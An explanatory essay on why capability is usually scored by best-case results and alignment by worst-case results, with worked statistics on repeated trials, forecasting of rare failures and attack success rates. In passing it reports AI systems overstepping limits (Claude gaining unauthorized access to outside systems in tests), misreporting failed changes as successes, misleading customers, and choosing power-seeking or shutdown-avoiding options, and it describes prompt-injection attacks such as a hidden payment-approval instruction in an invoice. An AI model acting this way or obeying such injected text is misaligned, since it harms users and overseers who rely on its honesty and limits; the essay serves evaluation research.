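# Unequal measurement standards in comparing how capabilities and alignment generalize

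## The claim that capabilities generalize further, and the two ways of scoring it

Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) system on one set of situations, and people then use it in others. The system may be unable to do the new work, or it may be able to do it but do it in ways that neither its developers nor its users wanted. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about which kind of failure to expect as systems grow more powerful. Many arguments about the danger of AI depend on the claim that ability carries over to new situations better than good behavior does. If that is true, a system could behave well in every laboratory test and become dangerous later, when it is capable in fields where nobody trained its behavior. But researchers tend to measure ability and good behavior by different rules when they compare them.

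### Capability, alignment and a change of task

Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it to, such as solving a class of problems. Alignment is how far a system's behavior follows what its developers and users intend, including when it could do otherwise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a capability as a task or function that a system can perform, and how competently it does so "in specific conditions", and alignment as a "propensity" to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. For example, being able to write a convincing scam email is a capability, while whether a model writes one for anybody who asks is a matter of its alignment.

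Suppose a furniture shop uses a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply) to answer customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. The developers trained it on thousands of such conversations, aiming for answers that are correct and honest. An insurance company then uses the same model for household claims, where the documents are longer, the rules are unfamiliar, and the customers have more money at stake. This difference between the conditions of training and use is called a distribution shift. Generalization is how well a property acquired in training holds in situations unlike the training ones. Both capability and alignment may or may not generalize.

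Now a customer asks whether the policy covers a burst pipe. The model might misread the exclusions and give the wrong answer, in which case its capability has not generalized. Or it might correctly conclude in its working notes that the policy covers the pipe, but discourage the customer from claiming, perhaps because short conversations had earned it good ratings at the furniture shop. In that case, its capability has generalized but its honesty has not. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalizes incorrectly to new data. Without the working notes, an observer would have trouble telling the dishonest reply from the mistaken one.

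Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort to draw a behavior out of a model by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The insurance company might type in a bare question and get a poor answer, then attach the policy and a worked example and get a good answer from the same model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for cyberattacks, therefore treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound, because someone with better software around the model or more computing power may get more out of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, says that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The audit cites results from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation made more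 difference on some tasks than changing the model version.

Elicitation also matters for alignment. A tester checking whether the insurance model will mislead customers can ask it one polite question or spend a week trying to provoke it, and is more likely to find a misleading answer in the week of testing.

### The claim and its reverse

Nate Soares wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that "capabilities generalize better than alignment". Soares expects that some AI system will eventually begin to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that the alignment its developers had admired will not generalize with its capabilities. The claim applies only once capabilities have begun to generalize really well, a transition Soares calls the "sharp left turn".

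In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues the opposite, that alignment generalizes further, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. By "alignment" Millidge mostly means reward modelling, the ability to tell good outcomes from bad ones. This is narrower than aligned behavior, since the insurance model might correctly label its own reply as dishonest if asked, and still have sent it. Soares and Millidge therefore do not quite contradict each other, because a model's grasp of human values could generalize well even if its conduct does not.

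The dispute continues. In *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes reviewed posts from both sides and described a sense in which each could be right. He traced part of the disagreement to different pictures of supervision. In the optimistic picture, people stay involved as an AI system makes discoveries and can say what they want whenever a new option appears. In the pessimistic picture, the system keeps learning on its own, and each discovery gives it options that its training never covered, so it keeps producing its own distribution shifts. Byrnes concluded that he was "mostly pessimistic", but with considerable hedging.

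For anyone hoping to settle the matter by measurement, the discussion under Byrnes's post is at least as interesting as the post. Byrnes held there that nobody can resolve the argument by observing existing models, because the sharp left turn has not happened to them. A commenter answered that if progress is continuous, each generation of models tells us something about the next, and a turn without any warning would be a surprise. Soares had already taken a position like Byrnes's, writing that the ability of language models to answer moral questions is weak evidence either way. If Soares and Byrnes are right, tests on today's models bear only on a more modest claim, namely that capability already holds up better than alignment under the shifts that testers can produce now. That claim matters in its own right, and it is one that test results could support or undermine, provided the scores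 for capability and alignment are comparable. (Byrnes was writing in January 2025 about the models then available to the public. Whether later models are still on the near side of the turn is a further question.)

The claim concerns the generalization gap, which here means the difference between how well capability and alignment hold up under a distribution shift. Machine-learning textbooks use the same phrase for the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data.

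### Best, average and worst

A model's answers vary, often even when the question stays the same. A test therefore produces a set of results, and whoever reports it has to choose how to summarize them. For example, the insurance model from earlier might answer ten questions about claims, with an expert giving each answer a mark out of ten (the marks used here are invented).

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
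|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

The best mark is 9, the worst is 2, and the average is 7. All three accurately describe the same ten answers. An engineer who wonders whether the model could ever handle such questions will look at the 9. A manager estimating customer satisfaction will look at the average, and the company's lawyer will look at the 2.

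A tester can also report only whether anything went wrong. If a mark below 4 counts as a failure, the row contains one failure in ten. But a tester who stopped after question 6 would have had a clean record, meaning a set of tests with no observed failures, even though the model was the same.

Suppose next that the expert marks each answer once for correctness and once for honesty, and that the two sets of marks are identical. A summary that reports the best mark for correctness and the worst for honesty will show 9 against 2. A reader may well conclude that the model's competence carried over from furniture to insurance and that its honesty did not, even though the seven-point gap comes entirely from the choice of summary.

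### Why the two get different rules

The two scoring rules can differ without anyone being careless, because each makes sense for its own purpose. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) explains why people who track the frontier of capability want to see the best case. Abilities that AI agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions) show today only under favorable conditions may soon be widespread, and governments and companies want time to prepare. Testing whether a task is feasible may take only a few runs, rather than the large sample needed for an average, with a person on hand to clear away obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. In the paper's own trial, an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store, at a cost of about $1,000 and with one avoidable human intervention.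 This shows that an agent can do the task, but, as the paper acknowledges, such a success may be little guide to how the agent would do on a typical attempt.

Alignment is judged mainly by its failures, since one sufficiently harmful act can outweigh any number of harmless ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) draws two distinctions between mainstream AI research and alignment research. Mainstream researchers have to show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. Mainstream research also optimizes average performance, whereas alignment research has to put a bound on the worst outcomes. Navaie therefore considers a benchmark score of 99.9% less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule those cases out. The two standards differ even more when a capability report uses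 the best case rather than the average Navaie describes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judges alignment by its worst cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It also searched roughly 481 million transcripts of models' actions in tests and training, and found no other case of similar or greater severity. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of those transcripts for closer review, mainly for signs of internet access. Four incidents in 9.2 million would hardly affect an average, though that fraction isn't a proper failure rate because many of the flagged sessions may have offered no opportunity for a break-in. Anthropic reasonably studied the incidents anyway, because any unauthorized entry into real systems mattered.

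Comparing the best result for a capability with the worst result for alignment can be misleading. After a distribution shift, the capability will look intact as long as one attempt succeeds, while alignment will look broken as soon as one response goes wrong. A model whose competence and conduct had both become slightly less dependable would then seem to have kept its competence and lost its alignment. The error can also run in the opposite direction, because a model with no failures on a short or easy test can make its alignment look more robust than it is. In either case, a difference in scores need not reflect a difference in generalization. Soares could still be right that capabilities generalize further, even if much of the evidence people offer for this claim has this defect.

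These are tendencies, with many exceptions. For example, many capability benchmarks, the standardized tests developers use to compare their models, report the average share of tasks completed. Kapoor and colleagues propose their best-case trials as a complement to tests of this kind.

Alignment results are often reported as averages too. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios involving such things as pressure to lie or to resist correction. Another model scored each response from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass, and the tested models were ranked by overall results. The top model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had a mean score of 4.66 and passed 90.0% of the scenarios. A reader who cares about the worst case would want to know what happened in the roughly ninety scenarios it did not pass. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects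 to this way of reporting in general, because a high mean can hide harms to minorities and failures in particular contexts.

Sometimes a single document uses both rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 compares an average, the rate of harmless responses, with that of an earlier model. It also reports an absence, stating that the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards).

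In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results. The share among alignment papers in general remains uncertain because the sample was small (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%) and only one person coded the papers.

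## Scoring capability by the best performance that can be drawn out

Saying that a model can do something means that there is at least one way of using the model that gets it to do it. Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example wants to know whether its model can work out the payout when two policies cover the same burst pipe. If the model gets such a claim right once, with correct working, it can handle that claim, even if it later fails. The company would learn much less from a failure, because the prompt may have been unclear or one of the policies may have been missing from the file. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on using test failures to choose new training data, similarly warns against reading a single failed item as a capability failure, because the model's output may have been unstable, the question ambiguous, or the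 answer-extraction software at fault.

Testers cannot show that a model is unable to do something, because they would have to try every way of using it. They therefore have a reason to try again after a failure and to stop after a success, which is enough to push capability scores toward the model's best performance.

A success counts only if it is genuine. A model may instead have memorized the answer, guessed it, or exploited a flaw in the grading. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's results, reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on software tasks longer than eight hours.

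### What it takes to have a capability

Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone displays on a particular occasion. Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply this distinction to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* In their example, someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries still has that ability in a badly lit room, even if they get every vase wrong there. Similarly, a language model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, although nothing inside the model has changed.

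Harding and Sharadin hold that, roughly, a model can do X if there is some set of circumstances in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries. "Trying" is shorthand and implies no intention. A model tries to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. They suggest testing for this by changing the question and seeing what happens to the answer. If someone tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the reply is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. If the question changed to 23 + 35, the model would still reply "57", whereas a model that was adding would answer 58. The adding model would also still answer 57 if asked for "the sum of 23 and 34".

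This account requires reliable success, but only in one favorable set of circumstances. If the insurance model handles nineteen out of twenty double-policy claims correctly with one prompt, it has the capability, even if every other prompt fails. One correct payout would not be enough. Harding and Sharadin point out that a program choosing every word at random has some chance of producing any correct answer, and nobody would credit it with the corresponding abilities.

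This qualifies the existence claim at the start of this section. One genuine success shows that a model can solve a particular problem, but it is only weak evidence that the model can solve problems of that type, which is usually what people want to know. Harding and Sharadin let the required reliability vary with the capability, since a tester may be concerned if a model produces harmful outputs such as hate speech in even one situation.

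The reliability requirement is also easier to meet than it looks, because it depends on what counts as the circumstances. Harding and Sharadin include the software around the model and the method of drawing answers from it. Suppose the insurance model gets a certain kind of claim right only 5% of the time. If the company draws a hundred answers and has a perfect checker pick out a correct one, the system succeeds more than 99% of the time. One could attribute the capability to the model under these circumstances, or to the model and checker together. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention, and suggest that very elaborate surrounding software can amount to a new model. A tester can therefore meet the reliability requirement and still report a best case, by choosing the circumstances that produce it.

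The condition about trying also affects comparisons of capability with alignment. Harding and Sharadin propose a testing procedure that discards every output in which the model was not trying to do X and looks for reliable success among the rest. Suppose the insurance model receives ten claims, calculates six payouts correctly, and in the other four cases persuades the customer to withdraw. This procedure would count six successes in six attempts. A test of its honesty would include the four discarded cases and give it six out of ten. Each score is reasonable for what it measures, but if a change of task makes a model stop trying, its alignment score will fall while its capability score stays the same. Harding and Sharadin do advise caution about claiming an ability when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

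### The means of elicitation

A tester can vary many circumstances. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including how the tester accesses the model, the model's settings, the tools it can use, the computing budget and the prompting technique.

Prompts are the easiest thing to change. A tester can put a few solved examples before the question, or ask the model to reason step by step. Harding and Sharadin think solved examples mostly help by getting the model to attempt the intended task, whereas step-by-step reasoning makes the model more likely to succeed once it is attempting that task.

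Access to tools can improve a model's performance in ways that rewording the prompt cannot. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. A model that doesn't know the answer has to search for the director's name, then for that person's nationality. If the tester allows only one search per attempt, asking the question a thousand times will not help. Zhai and colleagues therefore count the permitted rounds of interaction separately from the number of attempts.

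The software that connects a model to its tools, often called a scaffold, can affect performance as much as the model does. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, in which an agent must fix real software faults. One model, Devstral-2, solved an average of 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in one with more features. A tester who had only the second scaffold would have badly underestimated the model, and could not have known it from the results. Temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, also affected scores. In the minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained specially for such work, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at a temperature of zero.

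Fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small set of examples, is the most intrusive method. Strictly speaking, it produces a different model, but Harding and Sharadin count it as indirect evidence about the original, because an ability that appears after very little extra training was probably there already. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

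The simplest method is to ask the model again. A model's output usually involves some randomness, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. Researchers have two standard statistics for summarizing repeated attempts.

### At least one success, or all successes

Let q be the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − q)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

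pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

The chance that all k succeed is

pass^k = q^k.

With a single attempt the two are equal, and they move apart as k grows. For ten attempts:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in ten (pass@10) | Ten successes in ten (pass^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | almost 0 |
| 30% | 97.2% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 34.9% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90.4% |

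Pass@10 hardly distinguishes a model that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 99% of the time, and pass^10 hardly distinguishes a 5% success rate from a 50% one.

In practice nobody knows q, and the tester has to estimate both statistics from N attempts with C successes. The obvious method is to put C/N into the formulas in place of q. But this gives values that are on average too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the unbiased alternatives, which go back to earlier work on code generation and customer-service agents. Write binom(a, b) for the number of ways of choosing b things out of a, counting it as zero if b is larger than a. Then

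pass@k ≈ 1 − binom(N − C, k) / binom(N, k)

pass^k ≈ binom(C, k) / binom(N, k).

Suppose the insurance model attempts the same claim ten times and succeeds three times, and the company wants the figures for k = 2. Ten attempts form 45 possible pairs. Both attempts failed in 21 of these pairs, and both succeeded in 3. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 1 − 21/45, or 53.3%, and the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 6.7%. The obvious method, which treats the observed 30% success rate as the true rate, would have given 51% and 9%.

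Milletarì and Kundu stress that the tester should calculate these statistics for each task before averaging across tasks. Imagine two models that both succeed on half of all attempts. Model A has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Over twenty attempts per task, model A will almost certainly solve each task at least once and will almost never solve one every time, so it scores about 100% on pass@20 and about 0% on pass^20. Model B scores 50% on both. The overall success rate does not distinguish the two models.

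More attempts also cannot replace more tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found that treating the 400 attempts as independent evidence made the margin of error almost three times too small. Repetition makes a score more precise for the tasks in the test, but it doesn't show how well the capability generalizes to other tasks.

### Results from repeated trials

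Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model, scaffold and temperature ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. With the scaffold used in its training, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. Averaged over the tasks, it had a 52.9% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts and a 15.5% chance of solving it all five times. If every task had been equally hard, these chances would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because some tasks were easy for the model and others were nearly impossible.

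The experiment also casts doubt on the usual practice of running a benchmark once. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be luck.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider spread. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 customer-support tasks, such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance policy. The agent talks to a simulated customer, who often leaves out necessary facts until asked, and it must follow the company's written policy. A program then checks whether the company's database is in the correct state, so any missing, wrong or extra change counts as a failure. Eighteen models each attempted every task twenty times. Results for five of them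 are below, with each model's rank among the eighteen in brackets.

| Model | Average success (pass@1) | At least one success in 20 (pass@20) | 20 successes in 20 (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% (1st) | 79.09% (9th) | 47.53% (1st) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% (2nd) | 91.12% (2nd) | 30.62% (3rd) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% (5th) | 71.01% (11th) | 46.89% (2nd) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% (6th) | 93.89% (1st) | 17.60% (6th) |
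| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% (7th) | 89.35% (3rd) | 10.93% (9th) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are a real example of models A and B. Their average success rates are within a percentage point of each other, but Kimi-K3 never solved 31 of the tasks and solved 68 every time, while GPT-6 Astra never solved 147 and solved 231 every time. Kimi-K3 is therefore more capable by pass@20, and GPT-6 Astra by pass^20. There is no neutral way to choose between the two measures without knowing what the model is for.

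(The pass^20 figures are somewhat generous. Li and colleagues used the simpler method of estimation, in which a task with 19 successes out of 20 still contributes about 36%. Kimi-K3's 68 perfect tasks are 13.4% of the total, not 17.6%.)

The choice of statistic also affects conclusions about training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and its average success rose from 51.70% to 60.78%. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions by best-case standards, the difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20. The training seems to have made the model more dependable at tasks it could already do sometimes.

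Zhai and colleagues found a different pattern with a small model that answered questions by searching documents. On 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, the original model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained version solved five questions that the original never solved, and failed on one that the original did solve. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the model could do. They may be right, but the two versions differed on only six questions, and failing 64 times does not prove that a model can't solve a question. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail all 64 attempts slightly more than half the time.

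Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability as every problem it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. A deeper problem with this definition is that it counts most models as capable of solving everything, because they give at least a tiny probability to any sequence of words and so would eventually produce every answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on the same question about training, avoids this by setting a minimum chance of success below which a correct answer counts as a lucky guess. But the size of a model's capability then depends on the choice of minimum.

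### When repeated attempts are a fair measure

Pass@k is a fair measure when something can pick out the good answer. A mathematician who asks for a formal proof can run twenty attempts through a proof checker and keep the one that passes, so the nineteen failures waste only computing time.

Without such a checker, pass@k overstates the model's capability. Someone who receives twenty different answers to a medical question, only one of them correct, is hardly better off than someone who receives none. Guessing also scores well when there are few possible answers. On a question with four options, ten random guesses have a 94% chance of including the right answer.

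Failed attempts can also do damage. Thinkingbox restores the database before every attempt, but a hotel cannot undo the harm to a guest whose weekend booking the agent cancelled by mistake. Averaged over the models, about a tenth of the failures were wrong changes to the records, which the agent sometimes reported to the customer as successes. No company could offer this kind of service if the standard were at least one success in twenty attempts.

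### Success thresholds in METR's task lengths

METR states the required reliability explicitly in its measure of progress. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which its predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

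METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At 80% the bracket is 1/4. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. (This value of β is only for illustration. With a smaller β the horizons would shrink faster.)

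Metavert reports that, as of October 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, down from about 14.5 before it corrected an error in its statistical model. METR has published no horizon for several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already noted that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks. The published horizons therefore lag behind what the strongest models can do.

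According to Metavert, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and the 50% horizon now doubles about every 129 days. If the 50% horizon were four times the 80% horizon, as in the example, models would need two doublings, or eight to nine months of progress, to do at 80% reliability what the best model does today at 50%. Both thresholds are far from a best case and well below what an airline or a bank would call reliable.

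### Capability held to the worst case

Researchers have occasionally judged capability as they judge alignment, by looking for the worst performance. The best-known example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The attacker was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then threatening the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until it was too late. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a 2024 follow-up, tested three defenses, and newly trained attackers got past all of them.

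By its average performance KataGo is superhuman, and by its worst it loses to an opponent that a hobbyist could defeat. People generally describe it as a superhuman player with a strange weakness. They are less forgiving of a chatbot that is honest in almost every conversation and has a similarly strange weakness, although the evidence has the same form. (Testers of alignment do routinely report how often an attacker succeeds within some number of tries.)

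A milder worst-case test keeps the task the same and changes the wording. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2024) compared models' answers to several versions of each request, all with the same meaning. Llama-2-70B-chat scored about 9% on the worst wording of each request and about 45 percentage points higher on the best.

These results come from older systems, so they don't show how large the gap would be for a current model. Tests of agents from 2026 include some of the same variation. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the simulated customer phrases things differently on each attempt, so a model that succeeds twenty times out of twenty has handled twenty different conversations. But the customer is always cooperative and never misremembers a fact or changes the request halfway through. Nobody in the test searches for a conversation that would make the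 agent fail, as KataGo's attackers searched for ways to beat it, so pass^20 is still a considerably easier standard than a true worst case.

### The case for looking at the best performance

Best-case scoring has a strong defense when testers want to know whether a model is dangerous. If they underestimate the model, its developer may release something that helps people commit serious crimes, whereas overestimating it may lead only to unnecessary safeguards. Pass@k also suits the circumstances of people who would misuse a model. A criminal trying to break into a company's computers can make as many attempts as the budget allows, needs only one success, and will know when an attack has worked.

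If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five hundred attempts is above 99%. A tester who made only twenty attempts would have an 82% chance of seeing no success, and might then report that the model lacks the capability. So even a score meant to show the model's best performance can be too low. The average success rate would be an even worse measure of that best performance.

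The defense does not apply to whether anyone can rely on the model. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) compare AI agents to aircraft, which people trust because they fly repeatedly and in all weathers, and conclude that a single correct output "proves nothing". That is too strong, since one success proves that the model can do the task, which may be all that matters for estimating danger. But one success is of little use to the insurance company. If its model handles each claim correctly 95% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of handling twenty claims without a mistake.

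The same weakness affects claims about generalization. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on the furniture shop's questions but only 30% of the time on insurance claims. Customers would notice the drop at once, but pass@10 would fall only from almost 100% to 97%, and a report based on that figure would say that the capability had carried over.

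## Scoring alignment by the worst behavior found

A claim that a model will not do something covers every situation the model might meet. Suppose the insurance company assures its regulator that its model will not talk customers out of valid claims. A single dishonest conversation would refute this assurance, but even a thousand honest ones wouldn't prove it. For a capability claim, one genuine success is enough to show that the model can handle a particular insurance claim. A tester looking for misconduct therefore has a reason to keep testing after a good answer and to write a report after a bad one, which pushes alignment scores toward the model's worst behavior.

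Taken literally, the universal claim is false of nearly every language model, because unlimited attempts would eventually produce a dishonest reply just as they would eventually produce every correct answer. A usable alignment claim has to specify a tolerable rate, a number of tries, or a kind of failure serious enough to count. If the company promises only that its model misleads fewer than one customer in ten thousand, one misled customer doesn't break the promise. (The failure must also be genuine, since graders can misjudge conduct as well as correctness.)

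### How the worst result grows with search

The formula for pass@k works for failures as well as successes. If each try independently has a chance f of producing a failure, the chance of finding at least one failure in k tries is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

More attempts make a model look more capable, and by the same arithmetic they make it look less aligned.

A tester who searches more also finds worse failures, because serious failures are usually rarer. Suppose the insurance model misbehaves in three ways, at the invented rates below. The last three columns give a tester's chance of seeing each behavior at least once.

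| Behavior | Rate | 50 conversations | 5,000 conversations | 500,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a fact that would help the customer | 1 in 20 | 92% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| States something false about the policy | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Talks the customer out of a valid claim | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 5% | 99% |

If three testers examine the same model, the one who reads 50 conversations will probably report that it is sometimes unhelpful, the one who reads 5,000 will probably report that it makes false statements, and the one who reads 500,000 will almost certainly report that it cheats customers. The worst behavior found therefore means little without the number of conversations read, and a developer that tests thoroughly will tend to publish worse findings about its own models than a careless competitor will.

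In practice the chance of failure differs from one question to the next. If the questions have failure chances p1, p2 and so on up to pn, and the tester asks each one once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pn).

A few dangerous questions can account for most of this total. A tester who uses each reply to move toward the dangerous questions will find a failure much sooner than one who picks questions at random.

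### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A developer may run a few thousand tests on a model that will later answer millions of questions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict failures at that larger scale from the smaller set of tests, even when those tests produce no failures.

Their method depends on the fact that questions that get safe answers can still differ in how likely they are to produce a harmful one. One question might produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and another once in two hundred. Jones and colleagues call this chance the question's elicitation probability, and they measure it by asking the question many times or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply.

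They then take the ten highest probabilities in the test and use them to estimate how the highest one grows as the number of questions increases. Let Q(n) be the level that only one question in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−d),

where c and d are constants estimated from the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions therefore shrinks −log Q by the same proportion.

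Suppose the most dangerous question in a hundred has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in a thousand has a 1 in 1,000 chance. In base-ten logarithms, −log Q has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in questions, it reaches 2.25 at ten thousand questions and about 1.69 at a hundred thousand, which are chances of about 0.6% and 2%. The developer can therefore expect the most dangerous of the hundred thousand questions to produce a harmful answer about one time in fifty, even without having seen any harmful answers.

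Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using questions that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model, but a developer who only counted failures in the small test might have forecast zero. In a second experiment, they varied a model's standing instructions and forecast how likely it would be to choose a misaligned option, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in open-ended situations.

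The method is seriously limited for studying generalization because it assumes that the test questions and the later questions come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. The furniture shop could use it to forecast what would go wrong in a million conversations about furniture, but the insurance company would learn very little from it about claims.

### Attack success rates

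Developers publish many of their worst-case results in system cards, which report their tests of a new model. Several of these results concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey it as if it came from the user. For example, a dishonest claimant might submit a repair invoice containing a hidden instruction to approve the payment. The attack success rate is the share of these attacks that succeed within a given number of tries.

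Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked against many models. The last column below gives the formula's result for fifteen tries, assuming every try has the same chance of success.

| Model | Success in 1 try | Success within 15 tries | Formula for 15 tries |
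|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

All three reported figures are below the formula's, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Where the first attack fails, the next is also likely to fail. (The comparison between companies is imperfect. Anthropic's models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran on public services that may have had some.)

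Two other results from the same card show that attacks can succeed at similar rates but be spread very differently across scenarios. An automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of its tries against Opus 5 succeeded. In 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen, the rate was 0.54%. The coding successes were spread over 13 scenarios, while the computer-use successes, about 15 of them, all came from one. A company might be able to fix or avoid a single weak spot, but weaknesses in 13 scenarios suggest a more general problem.

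The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives new figures for Opus 5 on an enlarged version of Gray Swan's benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in one try 0.4% of the time and within fifteen tries 4.8% of the time, at least double the July figures. Nothing suggests that the model had become less aligned. The set of attacks had changed, and so had the test conditions, since filters now passed some requests to an older model. Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% and 1.0%. An attack success rate depends on both the model and the attacks, so rates from different cards are not comparable even when the benchmark has the same name.

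Attack success also varied with the kind of work. In the July tests, without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded in 0.45% of tries against Claude Mythos 5 when it was coding and in 29.7% when it was browsing the web. The attacks differed too, so the change of task may not explain the whole gap. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the browser attacks succeeded, so the worst result for the model alone was far worse than the result for the product that customers use.

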